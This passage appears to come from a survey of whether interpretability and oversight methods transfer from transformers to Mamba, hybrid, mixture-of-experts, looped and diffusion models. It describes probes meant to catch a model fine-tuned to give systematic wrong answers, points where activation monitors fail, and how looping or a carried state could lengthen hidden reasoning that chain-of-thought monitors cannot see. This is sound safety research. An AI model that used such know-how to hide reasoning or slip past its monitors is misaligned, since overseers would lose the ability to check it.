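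Other results depended on the architecture. GPT-2 relied on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in its early layers, whereas the Mamba models relied on them later. Only GPT-2 depended on the first token of the text. Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how slowly their contents decay. Cutting the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third had almost none. The formula predicts this, since only a channel with $g$ close to 1 can carry a subject to the end of a sentence.

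This experiment shows that the finer cut can reveal important routes, but it doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues' point about leaks. A drop in the answer's probability shows that the severed route mattered, but the absence of a drop is inconclusive because the model may have obtained the information from a neighbouring token. When the final token of Mamba-1 could not read its own position in the last nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues didn't explain this result, but it suggests caution about the method. A cut can put a model in a condition that never arises in normal use, so the effect doesn't always show what the connection normally does.

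### Tracing names through Mamba

The best-known circuit for a language task, which supplies "Mary" after "John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small, relies on attention heads that Mamba does not have. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Name-mover heads attend from the final "to" back to the names and copy "Mary", while S-inhibition heads suppress "John". Negative name-mover heads lower the score of "Mary", according to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025).

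In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the parts of Mamba that identify the indirect object without attention heads. They chose a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers that completes about 96% of these sentences correctly. Most of their tests used three names. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, so the correct answer is "Lucas".

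They first blocked every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were needed for every type of sentence. Layer 39 was always unblocked first and had a large effect. Its convolution shifted each name one position forward before storing it. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same delay in the induction circuit, so researchers tracing other circuits in Mamba can check for it there too.

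Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed the model's answer by editing the activations entering layer 39's state. They averaged these activations for each name, then subtracted one name's average from a sentence's activations and added another's. The model then scored the new name above the old one more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable, but those for the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones, were much less so. Some earlier layer must therefore have marked them as repeats, information the model needs to rule them out.

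Finally, the researchers used automated tools to remove connections that the task did not need. The remaining network still got 88% of new sentences right. They concluded that circuit-finding tools work well on Mamba, which seems fair for a model of this size. However, the list of components that researchers had compiled for GPT-2 was of little help, and their description of Mamba is much less complete than the one for GPT-2. They did not establish how the layers before 39 combine the names or how later layers decode the answer.

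### Attention heads in hybrids

Most large models that use state-space or linear layers are hybrids that keep some attention layers, so findings about heads might survive in those layers. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* using function-vector heads, whose output represents a task the model has inferred from examples, such as naming a country's capital.

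To find heads that carry information about a task, the researchers gave a model ten correct examples of the task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then gave the model shuffled examples, which don't reveal the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct examples. If the right answer's score rose, the head carried information about the task. They tested two transformers, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from 33 datasets. Of these, 17 tested knowledge the model already had and 16 tested its understanding of a given passage.

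In both hybrids, the heads that mattered most for recalling knowledge were mainly attention heads. This is striking in Zamba2, which has 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, but less surprising in Hymba, where 800 of the 832 heads are attention heads. Adding the averaged outputs in the attention heads considerably improved the hybrids' answers to prompts without examples, while adding them in the Mamba heads improved the answers only slightly.

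In Mamba-2 on its own, by contrast, adding the averages barely changed the answers, although removing the same heads hurt it about as much as it hurt other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect that each of its heads is too small to represent a whole task. On tasks that required understanding a passage, the important heads were more scattered in most models, and adding their outputs helped less reliably. The models also had different training data, which weakens the comparison. Even the two transformers differed somewhat from each other.

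If large hybrids divide the work in the same way, the 15 full-attention layers in Qwen3.5 may contain many of the heads that researchers already know how to study. Someone investigating in-context learning in that model should probably start with those layers. They would still have to check the linear layers, because in Hymba the attention heads alone could not match the effect of both types of head together.

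Mixture-of-experts layers leave attention intact but make the effects of an ablation harder to interpret. If a researcher changes an activation, routers in later layers may choose different experts, and Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new routing. The number of possible routes is also a problem, since a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts can choose among about 1.4 trillion combinations. A researcher could force the routers to keep their original choices, but would then be studying a model that behaves differently from the real one.

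### Two sets of heads for one effect

A circuit study can also find components that matter and still be wrong to call them the circuit. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, show how this can happen in Mamba-2. They studied a counterpart of the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to put a lot of attention on the first token. Attention sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Mamba has no such constraint, but it has a gate that controls how strongly each token writes to the state, and this gate opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

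In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, about 5% of the heads had gates that responded to the start of a text but not to other kinds of boundary. Removing these heads raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens by 1.70 nats more than removing random heads did. Each additional nat of loss divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. The intact model also retrieved a fact from a text of 1,024 tokens in 30 out of 30 trials, but without these heads it failed every time. Removing the same number of random heads did no harm.

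The result of this apparently successful search for a circuit depended on how the heads were selected. Selecting those with the highest activations instead gave a set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set. Removing this second set raised the loss by 2.40 nats.

The 13 shared heads might have explained both results, so Jiang and Zhang also removed only the heads unique to each set. On the first eight tokens, only the heads unique to the first set still mattered (0.82 nats), so the second set's effect there probably came mostly from the shared heads. When the model had to predict a new line, both groups mattered (6.58 and 1.68 nats, respectively). In a smaller Mamba-2 model, the heads unique to the second set had most of the effect. The evidence against a single circuit is therefore strong overall, but weaker for the largest model's first eight tokens than the small overlap suggests.

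The gates were a poor guide to what the heads do. Altering the gate signal in the selected heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A monitor that tracked the gates of the first set could miss both the computation in those heads and a change in the others.

Jiang and Zhang suspect that this happens because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one gate, which has to respond to several kinds of boundary. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own gate, and the channels they selected did carry the effect. Four transformers also lacked the overlapping groups of heads found in Mamba-2. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative. The study did not cover hybrids. Jiang and Zhang advise researchers who have located a circuit to select components again by a different method, then remove only the ones that the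 two selections don't share, which takes little effort.

### What counts as the same circuit

Whether a finding has survived depends on what must stay the same. Trott, writing about language models in general, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. The table applies them to the induction circuit that Wang, Ge and colleagues traced in Mamba.

| Correspondence | What has to match | The induction circuit in Mamba |
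|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Matches: it retrieves the token that followed an earlier copy |
| Relational | How the components interact | Partly matches: a convolution replaces the previous-token head, and both steps can happen in one layer |
| Positional | Where in the model they are | Only relative depth is comparable, since Mamba has twice as many layers as the transformer in the study |
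| Developmental | When in training they appear | Unknown without saved versions from Mamba's training |
| Configurational | Which region of the weights or activations they occupy | No direct match in the weights, which have different shapes |

Even among transformers, the same kind of head can appear in different layers. Trott examined previous-token heads in transformers of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine copies of each size that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. The layer in which it appeared varied considerably more than the timing. A head's absence from the expected layer of a new model is therefore not reason alone to think the circuit is gone.

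For safety work, the kind of match needed between architectures depends on the use. A researcher who wants to predict when a model will copy text from its prompt needs only a functional match, and the induction circuit in Mamba provides one. Switching off the copying requires knowing the circuit's position, which researchers have to find again in every model. A developer who wants to catch a dangerous ability as it forms during training would benefit most from a developmental match, but there is very little evidence on whether circuits outside transformers develop the same way.

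Similar activity is weak evidence of similar function. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and reported a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their functions. Within a single model, Jiang and Zhang found that some heads responded to text boundaries in much the same way as the heads they had selected, but removing these other heads had different effects from removing the selected ones.

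### Findings that shape new designs

A finding can also survive because developers use it to build the next architecture. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, such as H3 and BASED. According to Ali and colleagues, H3 in turn inspired the layers of Mamba, an architecture without attention heads.

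If Mamba's designers drew on earlier work that aimed to reproduce what induction heads do, that partly explains why its circuit resembles the transformer's, and the resemblance is weaker evidence that any network trained on text will arrive at the same solution. An architecture designed without induction heads in mind might differ more. But developers will probably keep testing new layers for copying and recall, since models need both, so this circuit is more likely to survive than most.

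Potts's examples are improvements in capability. On safety, Potts is optimistic about the long run but knows of no comparable success so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no one identified a circuit that caused it. Understanding induction heads helped developers build layers that recall text better, but nobody has yet traced the circuit an overseer would need to tell whether a model is flattering its users, even in a standard transformer.

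## Whether steering, probes and feature dictionaries survive

Steering vectors, probes, the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders all work with directions in a model's activations. If flattering users corresponds to one such direction, for example, an overseer can measure how far the activations point that way, or push them the other way, without tracing a circuit. These methods need activation vectors but no attention heads, so a change of architecture should disrupt them less than it disrupts circuit analysis.

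Steering, probes and feature dictionaries can transfer to a new architecture in three senses: the method may run on it, the method may work as well as it does on a transformer, or researchers may be able to reuse a probe or dictionary trained on an older model. Many studies show that a method runs. Fewer compare how well it works on the new architecture and on a similar transformer, and there is hardly any evidence on reuse.

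### Four ways to use an activation vector

To make a contrastive steering vector, a researcher collects pairs of prompts in which one shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations at some layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the residual stream should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely.

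A linear probe leaves the model alone and only reads from it. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, sets the weights $w$ and $b$.

The tuned lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An older version, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix $W_U$ directly to the stream at that layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for the layer:

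$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector as $\hat{h} = W_d f$, where each column of $W_d$ is the direction for one feature. The columns form the dictionary, and researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

State-space models and hybrids have a residual stream too, so researchers can apply all four methods to them directly.

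### The first test on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests steering, the tuned lens and probes on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, the second of which uses a form of linear attention. It compares a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2. It leaves out a hybrid model because that model contains attention layers.

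To test steering, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and a survival instinct. One question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They computed each steering vector from the activations at the answer letter, then measured how much it changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

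Steering worked on all four models and had the most effect in the middle layers. The largest change was about 15 percentage points in Mamba, for the survival instinct, and 20 in BTLM, for hallucination. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers. Sycophancy barely changed in either of the smaller models. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of steering in every model, because Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect at each strength.

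They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because of their compressed state, so they also computed a steering vector for the state itself:

$$v^{\text{state}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

Adding a steering vector changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive. This is probably because changing the residual stream also changes what the model writes to its state.

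State steering has the practical advantage that it can work with a single change. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token the model generates, but Paulo and colleagues changed a whole story by altering RWKV's state once, just before the answer. A vector made from "Use French" and "Write in English" made the model write a story about dogs in French. They gave examples but no success rate.

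The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers. Its predictions improved with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer. Mamba's early layers were harder to interpret, probably because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, which made the lens tend to return the current input token instead of a prediction.

The probe experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" but make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This imitates the situation of an overseer who can check easy answers but needs to know when the model gives a wrong answer to a hard question.

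A probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. On squaring and modular arithmetic, probes did about as well as guessing in both models. A detector trained without any Bob questions, and meant to flag them as unusual, did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

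On these models, then, probes worked at least as well as on a similar transformer, while steering was somewhat weaker.

### Editing facts and scaling activations

Changing a fact is a more precise intervention than changing a general behaviour. ROME, the rank-one editing method, changes facts in transformers by altering a feed-forward matrix. Mamba has no such matrix, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* had to find where Mamba recalls facts and which of its matrices to edit.

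To locate a fact, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used causal tracing, but instead of adding noise they replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in a prompt about which sport he played. For each activation they restored, they measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and an activation brought it back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.5. Across 400 facts, activations mattered most at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern.

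The parts responsible for recall were less distinct in Mamba. In a transformer, feed-forward outputs affect recall at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests where to edit. No part of Mamba had such a limited role, so the researchers tried ROME on three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 facts. Edits to all three worked in a range of early and middle layers, and worked best on the matrix that writes each layer's output to the residual stream. ROME therefore worked on Mamba, but the researchers had to search again for where to apply it.

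Sharma, Atkinson and Bau also tested whether a simple linear function could replace the computation that gets from a subject to a fact about it. The function gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact, compared with 11 for a similar transformer. They suggest that recall happens at the end of the subject because a model that reads from left to right can't identify the subject any earlier. If so, hybrids and looped models should show the same pattern, but diffusion models might not, because they can also use later tokens.

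*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses "steering" in a rather different sense. The researchers looked for a layer that seemed to be an information bottleneck in Mamba, then multiplied the activations of selected directions in that layer by 5 or 2. They chose these settings using general text. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

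The result shows that researchers can improve a recurrent model by changing its activations, but it is little evidence that they can make one safer, because the benchmarks measured abilities such as answering questions. The "bottleneck" is also wider than the word suggests, since the method selected 668 of 768 directions, or 87%, in the smallest Mamba model.

### Steering a hybrid with experts

These experiments used models few people would deploy today. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which is less than a tenth the size of the largest Qwen3.5 but has the same mix of Gated DeltaNet layers, attention layers and experts.

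Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and then, for each of five traits such as autonomy and persistence, trained a probe on their features. Each probe gives every feature a weight, and multiplying the dictionary by these weights gives a steering vector, $v = W_d w$.

In 50 simulated tasks, the model without steering asked the user for help 1.04 times per task and made 0.30 other tool calls, such as running code or searching the web. Adding twice the autonomy vector reduced requests for help to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls to 2.10. At more than five times the vector, the model stopped producing usable tool calls. Most of the other vectors also mainly changed how readily the model acted without asking, so Yap concluded that they affected one general tendency, not five separate traits.

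A probe can detect a trait accurately even when steering with the matching vector doesn't control it. In one comparison, probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks used the same autoencoder and were about equally accurate, with $R^2$ values of 0.792 and 0.795. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but the risk vector only suppressed its requests for help. A monitor might still use the risk probe, but a developer couldn't rely on the risk vector to make the model more careful.

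Steering the model while it read the prompt changed its behaviour, but steering it only while it wrote its answer had no detectable effect. An overseer who noticed a problem halfway through an answer might therefore be too late to steer. Yap attributes the difference to the recurrent layers carrying decisions forward from the prompt. That is possible, but the study didn't test an ordinary transformer for comparison, and a transformer's KV cache could carry such decisions too.

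### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

If the universality hypothesis is right and different networks converge on similar features, researchers should find many of the same ones in a transformer and in Mamba. Wang, Ge and colleagues, who traced Mamba's induction circuit, also tested this. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small Mamba model and of Pythia, a transformer of similar size that had learned from the same text. They then ran both models on a million tokens and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity best matched each Pythia feature:

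$$\rho_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\!\left(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

The average best match between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. Wang, Ge and colleagues made two more comparisons to put that number in context. Matching Pythia with another Pythia model that had a different random starting point gave 0.76, and training a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match therefore arises even when the model doesn't change, and changing the architecture lowers the match by only 0.02 more than changing the starting point does. The Mamba comparison had a small advantage because Mamba has twice as many layers, and so twice as many features to choose from.

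Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons hardly matched, which supports looking for directions instead.

The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because they responded to the same theme with different strengths. Safety researchers most need evidence that features for concepts like deception are shared, but those features are presumably complex, and the evidence for complex features is weaker.

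*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a feature in Pythia. A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its overlap with at least one Pythia feature was above 0.35. Overlap was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which either was active.

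The highest overlap for any pair was 0.41. At that score, two features each active on 100 tokens would share about 58. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after seeing the range of scores and did not measure how much unrelated features would overlap. Two unrelated features each active on 58% of all tokens would also score 0.41 by chance. The study therefore adds little to the evidence from Wang, Ge and colleagues, whose comparison with a second Pythia model shows how close a match to expect.

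### A dictionary for the recurrent state

All these dictionaries describe the residual stream and don't show what a linear layer has stored in its state, which is a matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) presents a dictionary designed for that matrix. For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer writes the product of a key and a value to its state, so Young gave every dictionary entry the same form, $ab^{\top}$. With 128 numbers in each vector, an entry needs 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 that an ordinary autoencoder would need.

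Because the dictionary entries have the same form as the model's own writes, Young could replace a write with an entry. In the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%.

Young could also predict what an entry would do to the score of a later token:

$$\Delta \approx G\,(a\cdot q)\,(b\cdot u)$$

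Here $G$ is the share of the entry that remains after forgetting, $q$ is the later query and $u$ is the token's vector in the model's final matrix. An entry therefore has a large effect only if the layer retains it, the query matches it and it points towards the token's vector. For eight entries in the small Qwen model, the formula predicted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98.

The method did not work on every model. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, swapping in a dictionary entry did no better than chance at the head Young tested. The formula and the attempts to steer generated text both failed on Mamba-2. Researchers can build dictionaries for recurrent memory, but they may need a new method for each kind of layer, and the existing method has yet to work on large models.

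### Patches that change which experts run

Reading activations with a probe is no harder in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. Changing them is less straightforward, because the change can lead later routers to choose different experts. The results can therefore be badly misleading.

Suppose a later layer has two experts and runs whichever scores higher. Expert A adds 1 to the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "London", while expert B subtracts 2. The router gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.9, so A runs. A researcher now patches an earlier activation at strength $s$. The patch itself adds $0.5s$ to the gap, but it also changes the router's scores to $2.0 - 0.2s$ and $1.9 + 0.1s$. Once $s$ exceeds one third, B replaces A, and the gap falls by 3:

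$$\Delta(s) = \begin{cases} 0.5s & \text{if } s < 1/3 \\ 0.5s - 3 & \text{if } s > 1/3 \end{cases}$$

At full strength, the patch changes the gap by −2.5, so the researcher might conclude that the activation favours "London", but with the routing fixed, the same patch changes the gap by +0.5. The jump is usually smaller in real layers, because they usually run several experts and weight their outputs, and a switch tends to involve the experts with the least weight.

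Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this effect in Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). They replaced experts in up to three layers and recorded how much this changed the gap between the right answer to a multiple-choice question and its closest competitor. When they stopped later layers from switching experts, the average size of the change was still 91% of the original in Qwen and 93% in Gemma. Rerouting therefore contributed fairly little to the typical size of the change in these models.

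It did make effects much harder to predict. Running a separate patch for every component takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects from derivatives, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change. In the example above, the derivative at $s=0$ predicts +0.5 at full strength and misses the jump. With expert choices fixed, the average error of these estimates fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 in Qwen and from 0.12 to 0.001 in Gemma. Sampling the derivative at four times as many points between the original and patched outputs barely helped.

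Xu and colleagues developed a correction that estimates which experts will switch. On questions from one benchmark, it reduced the error by 60% in Qwen and 47% in Gemma. It also picked out more of the expert combinations with the largest effects, but it currently takes more compute than running the patches. A researcher with a short list of candidates would do better to run each patch twice, once with free routing and once with the original experts. The difference between the results is the effect of rerouting.

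The experts in mixture-of-experts models also make it harder to locate a fact. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the subject of a prompt and then restored the output of one mixture-of-experts layer. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for about half of the average recovery. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, the most promising expert did worse than the other active experts, but the pair the router had chosen helped more than other pairs did on average.

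These tests show that a layer can matter for a fact without any one expert being responsible for it. Someone editing the fact might find a single target in Qwen3 but have to change several experts in Mixtral. Lu and colleagues held the routing fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if the model could route to different experts.

Rerouting matters less for steering. Yap's autonomy vector may have worked partly by changing which experts ran, but a developer who only wants the model to ask for help less often can measure the vector's total effect. Rerouting becomes a confound when researchers want to explain why the vector works or predict its effects on untested prompts.

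### One layer, several loops

In a looped transformer, a researcher has to specify the loop as well as the layer. A layer's weights stay the same on every loop, but its input activations change. The layer might identify a name on the first loop and use it to answer a question on the third. A probe trained on activations from the first loop could fail on the third, and an autoencoder trained on both loops might describe neither well.

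*Inside the Loop* (2026) shows how to adapt the methods. The researchers trained small looped transformers on a task that requires following pointers from one item to another for up to 15 steps. They treated every pass through a layer as a separate depth, so a model with four layers and eight loops has 32 places to probe. They trained a linear probe for each place and each step of the task.

They adapted the logit lens by stopping after a given loop and applying the model's final matrix. For patching, they replaced the activations after that loop with those from a prompt with a different starting item, then ran the remaining loops. Neither method requires much new mathematics. But the models were small and had only one task, and nobody knows whether work is divided as neatly among the loops of a large language model.

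Steering a looped model requires accounting for the number of loops. If a researcher adds $2v$ to the same layer on each of four loops, the total addition is $8v$, assuming that nothing in between removes it. Yap's model stopped working at much more than $5v$, so a strength that suits one pass might break a looped model. If the developer raised the loop count from four to eight, the same setting would add $16v$. Researchers would have to retest a steering vector whenever the loop count changed, even if the weights stayed the same.

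Looping might make some methods easier to use. A model that learns to stop after different numbers of loops has to produce a usable prediction after each loop, so an overseer should be able to read its intermediate states with the logit lens. The resulting series of draft predictions would be much less informative than written reasoning, but it could show where extra loops changed the answer.

### Text that does not arrive in order

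Diffusion language models have no single next token by which to judge a steering vector. A researcher testing a refusal vector can't just check whether it makes the first word more likely to be "Sorry" than "Sure", because the model might fill in the sixth word before the first. By the time the model chooses the first word, the words already filled in may determine whether it refuses.

A researcher could measure the probability of "Sorry" at every step, but would have to decide which step to use. Judging the finished answer avoids this choice but requires generating and comparing enough whole texts to detect a difference. Researchers who study activations must also choose a step, because each position has a new vector at every step. A steering vector made when most of the text was still masked may not work at a later step.

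Barez and colleagues report that researchers have begun to study attention patterns and representations in diffusion models but still understand little about how these models work. Researchers could train probes and autoencoders on diffusion models, but there is so far much less evidence about how well these tools perform on them than on state-space models.

### Reusing a trained probe or dictionary

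Paulo and colleagues, Yap and Young each trained their tools on the same models they studied. They showed that researchers can make new tools, but not that old ones still work. Old tools often won't even fit a different model. Yap's steering vectors, for example, have 2,048 numbers, so researchers can't add them to a model whose residual stream has a different width.

Matching widths aren't enough either. Pythia and Mamba both had 768 numbers per token in the study by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Since the residual stream has no preferred axes, the same 768 numbers could mean "plural" in one model and nothing in particular in the other. A researcher would first need to learn a translation, for instance by running both models on the same text and finding the matrix $M$ that minimises

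$$\left\lVert h^{\text{new}} - M\,h^{\text{old}} \right\rVert^2$$

averaged over many tokens. The translated steering vector would be $Mv$. The shared features that Wang, Ge and colleagues found give some reason to think this could work for simple concepts, but they did not test whether a translated probe or vector would work.

Dictionaries may be especially hard to reuse, because training one twice can give different entries. When Young trained several dictionaries on the same state of the same model with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the entries matched closely. The dictionaries contained similar proportions of each kind of entry, so they were not arbitrary. But someone who had labelled the entries of one dictionary would have to start again with the next.

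Test materials are much easier to reuse. Paulo and colleagues took their questions and quirky tasks from earlier studies of transformers. Yap's 1,520 prompt pairs would also work on a new model, and making steering vectors directly from average activations would require little more than running the model on those prompts. Training new feature dictionaries would take more compute, since Yap trained each one on 200 million tokens.

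A company that uses probes to monitor a deployed model would therefore probably spend less effort retraining them than resetting the alarm threshold and checking how many real cases the new probes miss. It can't start this work until the new model exists, so unless it delays the release, the model may be in use before anyone knows how well the monitor works.

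## Whether monitoring of written reasoning survives

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works on text, so a company can use it on a new model from the first day, whatever the activations look like. But the reasons for trusting the text depend partly on the architecture. Korbak and colleagues relied on the standard transformer's limited depth as well as on models' tendency to write out their reasoning. A new architecture can remove the need to write out reasoning without changing how the text looks.

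### How much a model can do between tokens

Suppose a model with 60 layers has to follow 200 instructions, each of which uses the result of the one before. At each layer, attention can use results computed for earlier tokens up to the layer below, so information can move to higher layers and later tokens, but never back down. If the model reaches an intermediate result at layer 40, later tokens can use it only from layer 41 onwards, which leaves 20 layers for the rest. A longer text doesn't help, because it adds only parallel computation and every path still ends after 60 layers.

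Writing a token gets around this limit. The model picks a token after the last layer, and the next pass runs that token through all 60 layers again. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 60,000 layers of dependent computation, but the model can't go through more than 60 of them in a row without writing a token that a reader can see. The model would probably have to write several tokens along the way to get through the 200 instructions, unless one layer can carry out several instructions or there is a shortcut to the answer.

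Planning may not have shortcuts. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, shallow networks can't solve the general problem of choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. But such results concern the hardest cases as problems grow, and a particular harmful plan might be easy. The architecture therefore limits hidden reasoning, but the limit doesn't show which harmful plans a model could still work out without writing them down.

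### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a poor way to compare designs, because it is unclear whether steps such as normalisation count as layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead treats the model as a circuit and counts simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one. Summing $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, since the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A sum over 131,072 tokens in an attention layer takes 17 steps.

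The depth of a function $f$ is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size and $P$ over the paths from input to output. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for anything. Some points in a model's computation produce something people can read, usually a token. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch between such points:

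$$\max_{u \in R}\ \mathrm{Depth}(f_u)$$

where $R$ is the set of readable points and $f_u$ computes the point $u$ from earlier readable ones.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so published depth figures are upper bounds. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490, so the larger model has 27 times as many parameters but a bound only 2.6 times as high. Mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones, so the most common departure from the standard transformer doesn't weaken this argument for monitoring.

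Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. Redwood Research's version of the measure counts a point as readable if it outputs tokens whose meanings the model learned by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The point no longer counts if developers add outputs with no such meaning, make the tokens stand for another kind of data, or train through the tokens as if they were continuous values. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a point, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice, so a model that reasons in gibberish can still have a low depth.

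For a standard transformer with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers in its residual stream, Redwood's measure comes to roughly

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers in the stream and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes $52 + 17 + 17 = 86$ steps, for a depth of 5,160. Now suppose the developer runs the middle 20 layers four times. The other 40 still run once, so each token passes through

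$$40 + 4 \times 20 = 120$$

layer-steps, and the depth doubles to 10,320. Redwood says no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so this looped model would be within the usual range. Eight loops would take it to 200 layer-steps and a depth of 17,200, just outside the range.

### Looping and carrying a state forward

Looping adds depth to each token, but if the model keeps a separate cache for each loop, hidden computation can't continue indefinitely from one token to the next. A token on its second loop reads what earlier tokens computed on their second loop, so no hidden path exceeds 120 layer-steps, however long the text is. If a developer saved memory by keeping only the last loop's entries, a token on its first loop could read results from an earlier token's fourth loop, and hidden computation could build up over the whole text.

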